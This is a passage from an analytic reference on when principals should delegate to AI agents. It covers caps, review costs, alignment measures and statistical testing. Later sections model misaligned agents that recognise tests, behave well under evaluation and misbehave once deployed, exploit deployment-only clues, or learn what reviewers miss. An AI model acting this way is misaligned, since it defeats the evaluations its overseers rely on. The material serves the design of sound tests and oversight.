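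If bias instead falls as capability rises, stronger agents get looser caps and have no reason to hide what they can do. The principal then does as well as if she had known their capability. Experiments with trained agents and language models don't settle how bias changes with capability, so a company that ties an agent's permissions to its test scores is assuming, perhaps without having checked, that more capable agents are less biased.

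A cap works only when the actions can be put in order, as with amounts of money, doses or lunches. Bergemann and colleagues add that even then, a cap isn't always the best set of permissions, although it came close in their simulations.

### Who should decide where

Many choices can't be ranked on a scale, such as whether a robot crossing a room turns left or right. A principal can still limit the robot's autonomy by situation, letting it act alone in some places and handing control to a human in others. Researchers call this *adjustable autonomy*.

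Whether an agent should act alone or ask a human depends partly on how far a mistake would set it back. Suppose an agent in a gridworld picks the wrong move 25% of the time, a human does so 5% of the time, and asking the human takes one step. In a corridor where a wrong move means a ten-step detour, asking avoids an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 steps of detour, so the agent should ask. In an open area where the detour is only two steps, asking avoids an average of 0.4 of a step, so the agent should act alone. The error rates are the same in both places, so no single threshold on them could give both answers.

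In a larger gridworld, the cost of a wrong move depends on everything that happens afterwards. The usual way to handle this is to give every square and every possible decision-maker a value:

Q(s, d) = average of [reward + γ × V(next square)].

Here s is the current square and d is the party that decides there. The average covers the moves that d might make, and V is the value of continuing from the next square with the best party deciding at every later step. γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A program can learn these values by trial and error. It starts with guesses, lets one party move, and uses the result to adjust the guess for that square and party. Once the guesses are good, it lets the party with the highest value at each square decide there.

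In *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation Between Error-Prone AI and Human Agents*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022) tested a program of this general kind, which they call a manager. They built 25 gridworlds of 10 by 15 squares with randomly placed walls. One player represented the AI and learned its way around by standard trial and error. The other represented the human and used a model from cognitive psychology that gives more weight to recent and frequent experiences. In certain squares, a player had a 25% chance of ignoring what it had learned and making a move that took it off the best path. Some of these squares affected only the first player, some only the second, and some both.

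At each step, the manager chose which player moved. It didn't see the moves and learned only from the result of each game, which was 100 minus the number of steps if the team reached the goal and −100 minus the number of steps if it failed. After 20,000 training games, the team's largest gains were about 80% over the players working alone and 38% over a team whose manager chose at random. The improvement held as the error-prone squares grew from an eighth of the open squares to seven eighths.

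This reference's own arithmetic suggests where the gains come from. If the team passes through the three kinds of error-prone square equally often, a player on its own makes an error on 16.7% of those visits. A manager that picks at random has the same error rate, because it is as likely to pick the wrong player as the right one. A perfect manager lowers the rate to 8.3%, and the remaining errors all happen in squares where both players are unreliable. Adding a second player therefore reduces errors only if the two players fail in different places and the manager knows where each one fails.

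*Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, a later paper by Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, lets the players differ in speed and in the penalty for using them. Some move one square at a time and others two or three, and the manager can't step in until a move is finished. Suppose the penalty per turn is 1 point for a one-step player and 7 for a three-step player, plus 1 point for every turn whoever moves. Crossing six open squares then loses 12 points with the slow player and 16 with the fast one. If the two players' penalties are swapped, the totals become 48 and 4, so the better choice changes although neither player has become more skilled. The manager adapted to both sets of penalties, but the paper compares it only with random choice, so the results don't show how much it gained over always using the better player.

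These managers have to make a new choice after every move, which would tire a real driver who is repeatedly handed back control. *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024) instead presents a manager that can leave one party in charge for a while and step in only when needed, demonstrated on a simulated driving task with human and AI drivers.

In all of these experiments, both players have the goal of reaching the same square and differ only in how they fail, so the results concern skill and cost, not misalignment. The manager also needs thousands of practice games. Herrmann and colleagues treat delegation as the same kind of repeated gamble, in which the principal tries both arrangements and gradually favours the one that has produced higher payoffs. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning rule settled on the right arrangement as long as the payoffs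 in the boxes didn't vary too much. They point out that this approach becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because the principal makes real mistakes while learning.

The agent can also decide for itself when to ask. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) gives a break-even rule for an AI model that can work alone or consult others whose advice may be unreliable. If its ability is κ alone, ρ with reliable advice and κ − δ with unreliable advice, it should consult when the probability that the advice is reliable is above

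T* = δ / (ρ + δ − κ).

As a made-up example, suppose a model gets 70% of answers right alone, 90% with good advice and 50% with bad advice. It should ask for advice if it estimates a more than 50% chance that the advice will be good. If its accuracy alone rises to 80%, while good advice still gives 90% and bad advice still lowers accuracy by 20 points, the break-even probability rises to 67%. The formula leaves out any penalty for asking. A penalty equivalent to 5 percentage points of accuracy per question would raise the break-even probability in the first case from 50% to 62.5%.

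The same reasoning applies to an agent that asks a human. Training can teach an agent when to ask without anyone writing down a formula. In Overman and Bayati's simulation, the agent learned to ask near hazards and act alone elsewhere.

However, when the agent is misaligned, it matters a good deal who decides when control changes hands. An agent that decides for itself when to ask relies on its own estimate of what is at stake, which may be wrong exactly where the principal most wants a say. The robot that considers only prices is certain that the cheaper flight is better, so it would never ask about the traveller's mother. A separate manager that learns from the principal's own rewards would detect that trips near her mother's home keep going badly, provided it can tell those trips apart from the others.

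### When review is worth its cost

If nobody can tell in advance which situations are risky, the principal can check every proposal. Review catches some bad proposals, but it also blocks some good ones and takes time. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the tradeoff.

A good proposal is worth 1 to the principal and a bad one costs her 20. When she reviews proposals, she catches 60% of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 10% of the good ones. A blocked proposal is worth nothing, and each review costs her 0.2. If p is the share of proposals that are bad, review is better than letting the agent decide when

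0.6 × 20 × p > 0.1 × 1 × (1 − p) + 0.2.

The left side is the harm she prevents, and the right side is the value of the good proposals she blocks plus the value of her time. Solving for p gives a threshold of 0.3/12.1, so review is worthwhile only if more than about 2.5% of proposals are bad.

She also has the option of not using the agent, which is worth zero here.

| Share of bad proposals | Agent decides | She reviews |
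|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 2.5% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 5% | −0.05 | 0.26 |
| 8% | −0.68 | −0.01 |

Below 2.5%, she should let the agent decide. Between 2.5% and about 7.9%, she should review its proposals, and above that she should stop using it. If she could not review its proposals, she would have to stop using it at 4.8%.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If a bad proposal cost 200 instead of 20, review would be worthwhile once more than one proposal in 400 was bad. The threshold also depends on the reviewer. At the original cost of 20, if she caught only 30% of bad proposals, review wouldn't beat delegation until 4.9% of them were bad, and by then she would do better without the agent. With these costs, review is not the best arrangement for any agent unless the reviewer catches at least 31% of bad proposals. An organisation with a hurried approval step may therefore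 do better either to delegate fully or to stop using the agent.

Reviewing only some proposals can be better than reviewing all or none. Suppose 1% of proposals are bad, but all of the bad ones are in a recognisable fifth, such as bookings with a change of airport, so 5% of that fifth are bad. The principal averages 0.61 per proposal if she reviews everything, 0.79 if she reviews nothing, and 0.85 if she reviews only the risky fifth. Reading so many fewer proposals than if she reviewed everything should also help her stay attentive.

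All these figures assume that the agent makes the same proposals whether or not anyone checks them. An agent that pursues its own goals and has learned what the reviewer tends to miss could make more of its bad proposals of that kind, or keep them out of the risky fifth. A reviewer who used to catch 60% of bad proposals might then catch 20%, without becoming less careful.

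## How is a delegation threshold measured?

The thresholds for reviewing an agent's proposals were easy to calculate because the costs and error rates were invented, but an experimenter has to measure them. She needs a number for the agent's misalignment, a score for comparing the arrangements, and enough cases to detect a difference between them. Any of these choices can change the threshold, and in one published example the choice of score reverses the conclusion.

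### Measuring alignment and capability

In the box game, the experimenter sets Bob's misalignment as a constant, so there is no need to measure it. Most agents differ from their principals in less regular ways. Sourbut and colleagues use an alignment measure that works for any pattern of preferences. They first put two sets of valuations on a common scale, because a traveller who scores flights out of 10 may want exactly the same things as one who scores them out of 100. They subtract a central value from each set and divide by the size of what remains. Alignment is then one minus half the distance between the two sets.

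In the worked example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or the beachfront road. The cars slow each other down if they take the same route.

| Route of car 1, route of car 2 | Value to car 1 | Value to passenger 1 | Value to car 2 | Value to passenger 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| motorway, motorway | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| motorway, beachfront | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| beachfront, motorway | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
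| beachfront, beachfront | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Sourbut and colleagues subtract the midpoint of each column, which is always 3, then divide the column by its largest remaining value, which is 1 for passenger 1 and 3 for everyone else. Car 1 and its passenger then disagree most about the third row, which the car values at −1/3 and the passenger at 1. The distance between them is 4/3, so the car's alignment is 1/3. Car 2 and its passenger differ by at most 1/3, so its alignment is 5/6.

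They use the largest disagreement as the distance here to keep the numbers simple. In their experiments, they subtract the average instead of the midpoint and use straight-line distance. By this reference's calculation, the same two cars then have alignments of 0.24 and 0.90. Two papers can therefore report different alignments for the same agent if they use different distances.

With straight-line distance, the measure depends only on the correlation ρ between the two sets of valuations:

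alignment = 1 − ½√(2 − 2ρ).

An agent whose preferences are uncorrelated with its principal's has an alignment of 0.29, rather than the 0.5 a reader might expect. A correlation of 0.9 gives an alignment of 0.78, and an alignment of 0.9 requires a correlation of 0.98.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that any level of alignment can occur with any level of capability (the share of the attainable range that an agent achieves by its own standards), so an experimenter can vary one and hold the other constant.

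However, an alignment score isn't enough for a principal to decide whether to delegate. The next table is this reference's own calculation. It applies the correlation formula to Bob in the box game with the partial hint, counting each combination of contents and choice as one outcome. Alice earns 2 on her own.

| Bob's constant | Alignment | Alice's payoff if she delegates |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | 0.91 | 2.33 |
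| −1.6 | 0.90 | 1.83 |
| +4 | 0.80 | 2.00 |

The Bob with an alignment of 0.90 earns Alice less than the Bob with an alignment of 0.80. A drop of about 0.01 in alignment turns him from a good agent into a bad one, because it happens to change one of his choices. An experimenter who plotted Alice's payoff against alignment would not find a single crossing point. It would be better to plot the payoff against the constant itself, which distinguishes eagerness from reluctance.

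### How much a principal can lose

Sourbut and colleagues use their measures to limit how far the principals can fall short of the best possible outcome. With one principal, one agent and straight-line distance, their result reduces to

loss ≤ 4s(1 − alignment) + r(1 − capability)D.

Here s is the size of the principal's preferences, the number her valuations were divided by. D is the difference between the best and worst results the agent can get for itself, and r converts the agent's points into hers.

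Suppose she values ten outcomes at 0, 1, 2, ..., 9, so s is about 9.1. A perfectly capable agent with an alignment of 0.9 can lose her at most 3.6 points. If she would fall short by 5 points on her own, delegating is justified. If she would fall short by only 2, this limit alone can't determine whether she should delegate, since the agent may do far better than its worst case.

The limit becomes useless in larger problems. With a hundred outcomes spread evenly over the same range, s rises to about 26 and the limit to 10.5 points, which is more than she could lose by any choice. Sourbut and colleagues also find that their limits get looser as games grow and as the other measures fall.

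With several agents, it also matters how well they work together. Sourbut and colleagues measure separately how similar the agents' preferences are and how skilled the agents are at reaching a good joint result. They show that agents can share their principals' preferences exactly, play perfectly as individuals, and still leave the principals with almost none of the benefit they could have had. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

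A principal who knows all these measures still can't always predict her result. In the example with the cars, Sourbut and colleagues suppose individual capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a collective capability of 0.5. These values guarantee the cars a joint total of at least 7 out of a possible 8 on their own scale. If they get exactly 7, the passengers together lose between 0.875 and 4.5 points out of a possible 10. The loss depends mostly on which car gives way, because the passengers much prefer that car 1 takes the beachfront, while the cars' scale scores both outcomes the same.

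To test these relationships, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games. They drew the principals' valuations at random and adjusted the agents' valuations to give each pair the intended alignment. They then varied one measure at a time from 0 to 1 and held the rest at 0.9, with 25 games of about ten outcomes at each step. The principals' average result rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The general pattern held in further runs with up to about 1,000 outcomes and different fixed values.

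Random games may make misalignment look more gradual than it is, because adjusting an agent's valuations in a random direction spreads small disagreements across all the outcomes. By contrast, a booking agent that doesn't know the traveller's mother exists disagrees with the traveller about a few trips and agrees about the rest. The average over random games is a poor guide to those few trips.

### Estimating the measures from behaviour

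An experimenter who built the agent knows how it values outcomes. Sourbut and colleagues also ask what an observer could learn from a limited set of outcomes. She can measure alignment fairly easily from those outcomes if she knows what each was worth to the agent and to the principal. Capability is much harder to measure because it compares what the agent achieved with what it could have achieved, and she may never see the alternatives it passed over.

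If no payoff is negative, she can at least put an upper limit on capability by dividing the agent's payoff by the best payoff she knows was available. Suppose an agent could have earned 4, 8 or 10 and earned 8. Its true capability is (8 − 4)/(10 − 4), or 0.67, and her estimate is 8/10, or 0.8. If she has never seen anyone earn the 10, her estimate rises to 1, so the method overestimates capability most when nobody has explored the alternatives.

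Sourbut and colleagues tested these estimates on 100 random games with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes and confirmed that alignment was far easier to infer than capability. But the simulation gives the observer the agent's payoffs, which nobody can observe directly in a real AI agent. I think the result shows that capability is hard to estimate, but not that alignment is easy to estimate.

### Choosing the score

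When Herrmann and colleagues don't know which boxes will come up, they use a *net score* instead of the principal's expected payoff, which is the natural score for comparing delegation with an alternative. They call it a wrong choice to open a box that turns out to hold a negative amount or to leave shut one that holds a positive amount. The *loss* is the average amount at stake in wrong choices, and the *gain* is the average amount won by opening boxes that hold a positive amount. The net score is the loss minus the gain, so lower is better.

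For two people who face the same boxes, the loss alone ranks them exactly as expected payoff does. It equals the winnings of somebody who always guessed right, which are the same for both, minus the person's own expected payoff. Herrmann and colleagues propose the net score for cases where the agent's wider reach brings different boxes. A little algebra turns it into

net score = missed winnings − expected payoff.

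The net score therefore penalizes a decision-maker for every winning box left shut, even if leaving it shut was sensible. In an example made up for this reference, Alice always gets a box that holds 1. Half of Bob's boxes hold 3, and the other half hold −20 or 10 with equal probability. Bob shares her values, so he opens the safe boxes and leaves the risky ones shut. He earns her 1.5 on average, compared with 1 on her own. But his net score is −1 and hers is 1, so by the net score she should not delegate.

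In their appendices on two of the box examples, Herrmann and colleagues also count avoided losses as gains. The net score then equals the average result of opening every box minus twice the expected payoff. This score correctly ranks people who face the same boxes, but it doubles the differences between their scores.

The case in which Bob's constant is +4 or −3 shows how much the choice of definition matters. Alice's net score is −2 on either definition. For Bob, Herrmann and colleagues print −11/12, but their table gives −1 if only winnings count as gains and −22/12 if avoided losses count too. The last figure differs from the printed one because the gains in the table add up to 43, while the printed total is 32. By all three figures, Alice should decide for herself. But the gap in net score ranges from 1/6 to 13/12, while delegating would lose her only 1/12 of a point per box, so the gap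 should not be read as an amount of money.

### An example in which the score changes the verdict

In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so Alice leaves it shut and gets nothing. Bob again learns one amount that is not in the box. He values each amount at its square root, keeping the sign, so the four amounts are worth −20, 5, 10 and 15 to him. Alice pays him a $50 fee.

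| Value Bob rules out | Average contents | Bob's own average | What Bob does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 116.67 | 10 | opens |
| 25 | −25 | 1.67 | opens |
| 100 | −50 | 0 | leaves it shut |
| 225 | −91.67 | −1.67 | leaves it shut |

Alice does better to leave the box shut than to delegate to Bob, because on average the fee exceeds what he earns her. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate, since Bob's aversion to risk protects her from the $400 loss while still capturing moderate gains. Before the fee, however, Bob earns her only (116.67 − 25)/4, or about $22.92 per box. The text describes the fee as fixed, but the table in the appendix deducts it only from the boxes Bob opens, which are half of the total. On that reading, she loses 25/12, or about $2.08 per box. If she pays the fee for every box, she loses about $27.08 per box.

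| Way of counting | Alice decides | Bob decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score in the main text (lower is better) | −150/12 | −700/12 | delegate |
| Net score in the appendix (lower is better) | 750/12 | −400/12 | delegate |
| Money, fee paid only when Bob opens | $0 | −$2.08 | decide alone |
| Money, fee always paid | $0 | −$27.08 | decide alone |

The main text and the appendix also give different scores, and this reference's recalculation suggests why. The appendix's 750/12 for Alice comes from writing a gain of 400/4 as 100/4. Correcting this gives the main text's −150/12. For Bob, the appendix deducts the fee only from the boxes he opens. Deducting it from every box gives the main text's −700/12, but then leaving a box that contains −400 shut counts as avoiding a loss of 450.

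Under that last scoring method, Bob's score doesn't depend on the fee. He opens half the boxes, so a higher fee makes the boxes he opens worse and the boxes he avoids look worse by the same total, and these effects cancel. If he charged $1,000, his score would still be −700/12, and Alice would still be advised to hire him.

Herrmann and colleagues' 2026 conference version has the same two scores and advice as the main text. It refers readers to the extended version for the working.

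Expected payoff also determines the highest fee at which delegation is worthwhile, which is about $22.92 if Alice always pays and $45.83 if she pays only for opened boxes. At a fixed fee of $20, her expected gain would be $2.92. The example can therefore still show that a principal may sensibly pay a misaligned agent, but not at a fee of $50.

It is also unclear whether Bob's attitude to risk helps her. When he has ruled out 25, he opens a box that loses $25 on average, which an agent with her values would leave shut. Taking square roots shrinks a loss of 400 by a factor of 20 but a gain of 100 by only 10, so he worries less about the large loss than she does. If Bob had the same hint and her values, he would open the box only when he had ruled out −400. She would then come out $16.67 ahead on average after paying a fee of $50 per opened box, so his misalignment is what makes him too expensive.

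The result also depends on how the simulation breaks a tie. When Bob has ruled out 100, he is indifferent between opening the box and leaving it shut, and in the table he leaves it shut. If he opened it instead, his value to Alice before the fee would fall from $22.92 to $10.42, so the break-even fee would be less than half as high.

### How many cases an experiment needs

All the figures for the box games are exact, because someone can list every combination of contents, hint and constant. An experimenter with a larger environment has to run a sample of cases, and the average she gets will differ from the true one by chance. The *standard error* is the typical size of that difference. A common rule of thumb is to believe a gap between two arrangements only if it is at least two standard errors wide, which takes about

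4 × variance / gap²

cases. If she runs both arrangements on the same cases, the variance in the formula is that of the difference between their results in each case. Halving the gap quadruples the number of cases.

The next table applies the formula to the box that holds −5, 3 or 8 (this reference's own arithmetic).

| Bob | Gap between delegating and deciding alone | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
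| Aligned, sees the contents | 1.67 in his favour | 8 |
| Aligned, has the partial hint | 0.33 in his favour | 200 |
| Constant of +4 or −3, has the partial hint | 0.083 in her favour | 5,900 |

An experimenter who ran the last comparison on 200 boxes could easily find Bob ahead. Even with 5,900 boxes, she would find a gap of at least two standard errors only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. She would need about 12,000 boxes to find a gap that large four times in five.

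These numbers apply when Alice and Bob face the same boxes. If each faces a separate random set, the random variation between boxes no longer cancels out, and the experiment needs about 27,000 boxes for each of them. Running every arrangement on identical cases takes no extra effort in a simulation, and here it reduces the work by nearly 80%.

Close to a threshold, the difference in loss between delegating and not delegating shrinks to zero, so no sample is large enough to settle which side every agent is on. An experimenter can still report how precisely she has located the threshold. In the squared-error model where the agent knows everything and the human knows only that the state lies between 0 and 1, the threshold is the square root of the human's average loss. If the experimenter estimates that loss from 100 random cases, her threshold will be 0.289, give or take about 0.026 (two standard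 errors). She can then conclude that an agent with a bias of 0.2 is below the threshold, but she can't tell whether one with a bias of 0.28 is.

When payoffs change in steps, the spacing of the tested values limits her precision instead. If she tries Bob's constant only at whole numbers, she will learn only that delegation stops being worthwhile somewhere between −2 and −1. Even a million boxes at each whole number wouldn't narrow that range, so she would need to test −1.5 and then values on either side of it.

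Training adds another kind of chance variation, because two runs with identical settings can produce different agents. In the text gridworld with the part-time supervisor, for example, only two of three runs at 7 billion parameters reached a hidden performance of about 10. Thousands of test episodes with one trained agent measure that agent very precisely, but they can't show what the next training run would produce. The sample size for a claim about a kind of agent is therefore the number of separately trained agents.

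### Learning from experience when to delegate

A principal could also skip the measurements and learn by trying both arrangements. Herrmann and colleagues' repeated gamble between the two is a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem named after slot machines, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among several machines with unknown average payouts. Here the two "arms" are delegating and deciding alone. In each round, the computer draws a box, and the principal picks an arm and records her reward without knowing what the other arm would have yielded.

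If she always picked the arm with the better average so far, she might abandon a good agent after one unlucky box. The *upper confidence bound* rule avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In Herrmann and colleagues' code, she tries each arm once and from then on picks the one with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln(1 + t(ln t)²) / N),

where t is the number of the round and N is how often she has tried that arm. Suppose that by round 100 she has decided for herself 80 times, with an average of 2.1, and delegated 20 times, with an average of 1.7. The bonuses are 0.44 and 0.88, so the totals are 2.54 and 2.58, and she delegates next. As she gathers evidence about an arm, its bonus shrinks and its average matters more.

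Herrmann and colleagues' condition for success is that the rewards don't vary too much, which is a serious restriction for their own example. The bonus suits rewards with a standard deviation of around 1, but in the box game it is 4 to 5. The code runs 100 trials of 1,000 rounds each. If the rounds in a trial were split evenly between the arms, the standard error of the difference between their average rewards would be about 0.31, nearly four times the true gap of 0.083. The better arm would then have the better average in only about 61% of trials.

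The code printed in the appendix can't test that case. It shifts Bob's valuation by +2 or −2 instead of +4 or −3, and with the printed shifts, by this reference's reading, Bob opens every box. Alice does too, so both arms yield the same payoff, and the program counts either final preference as correct. Herrmann and colleagues also tried other set-ups, so the printed code doesn't cover everything they did. Still, anyone who wants to rely on the method should first run it on a case where the arms' payoffs differ.

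Alice loses little when a rule sometimes picks the wrong arm, because the gap is only 1/12. Trial and error works badly when mistakes are rare but cause very large losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns its principal 1 point more than she would earn alone in 999 cases out of 1,000, and loses her 5,000 points in the remaining case. She loses about 4 points per case on average by delegating. But if she tries the agent 300 times, there is a 74% chance that she never sees the 5,000-point loss. Her records will show a gain of exactly 1 point every time, with a standard error of zero, and the bonus in the formula is far too small to make her suspicious.

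To be reasonably sure the agent is worth using, she would have to rule out a disaster rate as low as 1 in 5,000, which is enough to cancel the gains. A rule of thumb in statistics is that n trials without a failure leave open a failure rate of up to about 3/n, so she would need about 15,000 delegations without a disaster. If the agent is as bad as I have assumed, she will almost certainly suffer at least one disaster before reaching that number, and it will do more harm than 4,999 good decisions could have done good.

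A disaster in a simulation does no real harm, so an experimenter can run random trials until one occurs. She can also run many cases of the dangerous kind and weight the results by how often such cases occur. This takes far fewer runs, but she has to know what kind of case is dangerous. Both methods assume that the agent behaves the same way in the trial as it will afterwards.

### Reporting a threshold

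A reader can use a published threshold only if the authors state what the alternative to delegation was, how they scored the results, which settings they varied and over what range, and how uncertain the figure is. For the box game with the partial hint, a complete statement might read as follows:

Delegating to Bob gives Alice a higher expected payoff than deciding alone when Bob's constant is between −1.5 and 1, a lower payoff when it is below −1.5, and the same payoff when it is above 1. These thresholds apply when the box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Bob's constant can take any value. They come from enumerating every case, so they have no sampling error.

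The shorter statement "Alice can tolerate a bias of 1" is consistent with the same results, but it would lead somebody with a Bob at −1.4 to turn down a useful agent. It also omits that a slightly more reluctant agent does harm while a much more eager one doesn't.

If an experiment used random cases, its report should also state the number of cases, whether all the arrangements faced the same ones, and how many agents were trained separately. If the curves never cross within the range tested, the result is only a limit on the threshold. For example, if an experimenter raises an agent's bias to 0.2 and delegation is still better, the threshold is above 0.2. Extending the curve to estimate the threshold would assume that the agent's behaviour doesn't change abruptly.

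Authors should also report the principal's payoff under each arrangement before fees and other costs. Readers whose time is worth more, or whose agent charges less, can then work out their own threshold. Herrmann and colleagues' table of all twelve cases in the $50 example lets readers do this, and without it no one could check their advice.

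## What if the agent's alignment is unknown?

Alice should delegate to Bob if his constant is between −1.5 and 1, but she can't use this rule if she can't find out his constant. A principal with a real AI agent is usually in the same position. She can still work out a delegation threshold, but it will apply to the probability that the agent is misaligned.

### A threshold for the chance of misalignment

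Suppose there are only two kinds of agent. Compared with deciding alone, delegating gains the principal G if the agent is aligned and loses her L if it is misaligned. If π is the probability that it is misaligned, delegating is better on average when

(1 − π) × G > π × L,

or, rearranged,

π < G/(G + L).

In a made-up example, a traveller's booking agent needs access to her bank account. An aligned agent gains her 1 point per trip and a misaligned one loses her 99, so the threshold for delegating is a 1% chance of misalignment. If she thinks the chance is 2%, she should book her own flights, even though the agent would probably serve her well. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss, L, to the gain, G. A spending limit that cut L to 9 without reducing G would raise the threshold to 10%, which is another reason for capped delegation.

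The formula depends on estimates, and people may misjudge how far an AI system's choices will be from their own. In the delegation model from *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, a person's ideal action is a general answer plus an adjustment for her own taste, while the AI picks the general answer plus a bias. She may underestimate the bias and believe that the AI's choice reflects part of her taste. If she thinks the bias is half its true size and that the AI's choice includes half of her taste adjustment, she expects a quarter of the squared loss she will suffer (this reference's own arithmetic). A traveller who underestimated L by the same factor would accept a 3.9% chance of misalignment instead of 1%.

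### What a test adds

Suppose the traveller starts with a 10% chance of misalignment, ten times her threshold. She gives the agent a test that aligned agents always pass and misaligned ones pass 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 such agents, 900 are aligned and pass, and 5 of the 100 misaligned ones pass too. The chance that an agent which passed is misaligned is therefore

5/(900 + 5) ≈ 0.55%.

She should now delegate. Without the test, her best option was to keep the decision. If she delegates only after a pass, she gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 99 ≈ 0.41 points on average.

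If misaligned agents recognise the test and always pass it, all 1,000 agents pass, and an agent that passes still has a 10% chance of being misaligned. She would then lose 9 points on average by trusting the test.

Even if few misaligned agents recognise the test, a pass may not justify delegating. With these numbers, a single pass justifies delegating only if misaligned agents pass less than about 9.1% of the time. If one misaligned agent in 20 recognises the test and the rest pass 5% of the time, their overall pass rate is 9.75%, which is too high. Repeating the test screens out only the agents that don't recognise it. If half of the misaligned agents recognise it, no number of passes will lower the chance of misalignment below 5.3%. Learning by repeated trial has the same weakness, because an agent waiting for a larger sum to steal has reason to behave well until then.

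*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations stay informative about deployment only if their designers account for the possibility that AI systems understand their circumstances and reason strategically. It proposes using game theory to check arguments that rely on test results. Three of the five authors had already built a game-theoretic model of this kind.

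### When the agent can't tell a test from the real task

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a principal who cannot punish the agent or restrict its options. She can only test it and then decide whether to deploy it. The agent chooses between a good action and a bad one in every test and again in deployment, but only the choice in deployment has real consequences. In deployment, a misaligned agent gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one, so it would rather not be deployed than be deployed and behave well.

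If the agent knows when it is being tested, it behaves well in every test and badly afterwards. The principal can prevent this by imposing *imperfect recall*, so the agent doesn't remember what it has already done. She might run several copies in parallel, or reset the agent to the same starting state before each task. If the tests also look exactly like the real task, the agent can't tell which one it faces and has to behave well with the same probability p every time.

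Suppose she runs N tests and deploys the agent only if it behaves well in all of them. The misaligned agent passes with probability pᴺ, so it expects

pᴺ × [(1 − p)R − p].

If it always behaves badly, it never gets deployed. If it always behaves well, it gets deployed and then does what it dislikes. Its best choice is in between, at

p = NR/((N + 1)(R + 1)).

The next table applies this formula to the traveller, with a 10% initial chance of misalignment and R = 9. The numbers are this reference's own calculations.

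| Tests | How often a misaligned agent behaves well | Chance that it passes every test | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 4.8% | −1.53 |
| 5 | 75% | 24% | 2.6% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 1.5% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 86% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.84 |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.90 |

With one test, she does better to keep the decision herself. With 50, she does almost as well as if she could see which agents were aligned. Adding tests makes a misaligned agent behave well more often, because any given task is less likely to be the real one, but it also gives the agent more chances to misbehave. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect always outweighs the first, so a misaligned agent is less likely to pass with each added test. They call this the *screening effect*.

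The table also shows a *disciplining effect*. After ten passes, delegating is worthwhile even though the chance of misalignment is 1.5%, above the 1% threshold. A misaligned agent that gets through still behaves well 82% of the time because it doesn't know it has been deployed, so it loses her about 17 points on average instead of 99.

An agent with more to gain is harder to catch. If R is 99, it passes all 50 tests 22% of the time. But it also behaves well 97% of the time once deployed, so she still expects about 0.86.

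If bad behaviour does less harm, the principal may even want to deploy an agent that she knows is misaligned. A misaligned agent never chooses to behave well more than R/(R + 1) of the time, because beyond that point deployment would be worse for it than staying out. With R = 9, that limit is 90%. Suppose the principal gains 1 from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one. She can run a large number of tests, set the pass mark slightly below 90%, and deploy every agent that passes. A misaligned agent will aim just above the pass mark, so she gains about 0.8 on average from deploying it, and 0.98 on average across all agents. If she could identify and turn away every misaligned agent, she would average only 0.90.

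#### What the result depends on

The figure of 0.98 holds only if the principal commits to the pass mark in advance. If she could change her mind, she would want to deploy every agent disciplined enough to be worth using, and the misaligned agent would then have no reason to behave well. Screening doesn't require this commitment. Without it, she can do as well as if she deployed only aligned agents, or come as close to that as she likes with enough tests, but she can't do better.

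Commitment matters much more if the agent remembers everything. The principal can still hide which task is real by drawing the number of tests at random, say from 0 to 99, and deploying the agent unless it misbehaves. With R = 9, a misaligned agent does best to misbehave immediately, in case the first task is real. She catches it 99 times in 100 and expects about 0.80 points. But one time in 100 she draws 0 and has to deploy an agent she hasn't tested, which loses her 9 points on average. She would do better not to deploy it, and an agent that foresees this can safely behave well for longer. Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, tests are worthless to her if the agent has perfect recall.

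The agent may also pick up clues about whether a task is real. Screening still works if every clue the agent might see turns up regularly in tests. A clue that appears only in deployment, such as a live bank balance instead of the invented one used in tests, defeats screening only if the agent is likely enough to see it. With R = 9, a large number of tests still catches almost every misaligned agent as long as the chance of seeing such a clue in deployment is below 10%. The number of tests needed also grows without limit as the agent gets better at recognising tests.

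Besides looking real, the tests have to be harmless, and the principal has to be able to tell good behaviour from bad. Judging behaviour is feasible for a mathematical proof but much harder for a project that takes months. Chen and colleagues suspect that the most valuable tasks may also be the hardest to simulate and check. They leave out what happens after an agent fails, and note that a misaligned agent may be less disciplined if it expects a successor with similar goals to replace it. But they also deliberately assume an extreme kind of misalignment. If the agent would rather behave well than not be deployed, the principal can get it to behave well essentially all the time. The paper is entirely theoretical, so it doesn't show that any existing AI system responds to uncertainty about tests in this way.

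### Limiting what the agent knows

A principal who can't convincingly test whether an agent is aligned can still limit the harm it could do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who decides which patients receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each age group benefits, but not which patients. An AI with more data about the patients could find out. It is either aligned and tries to maximise her payoff, or misaligned and tries to minimise it.

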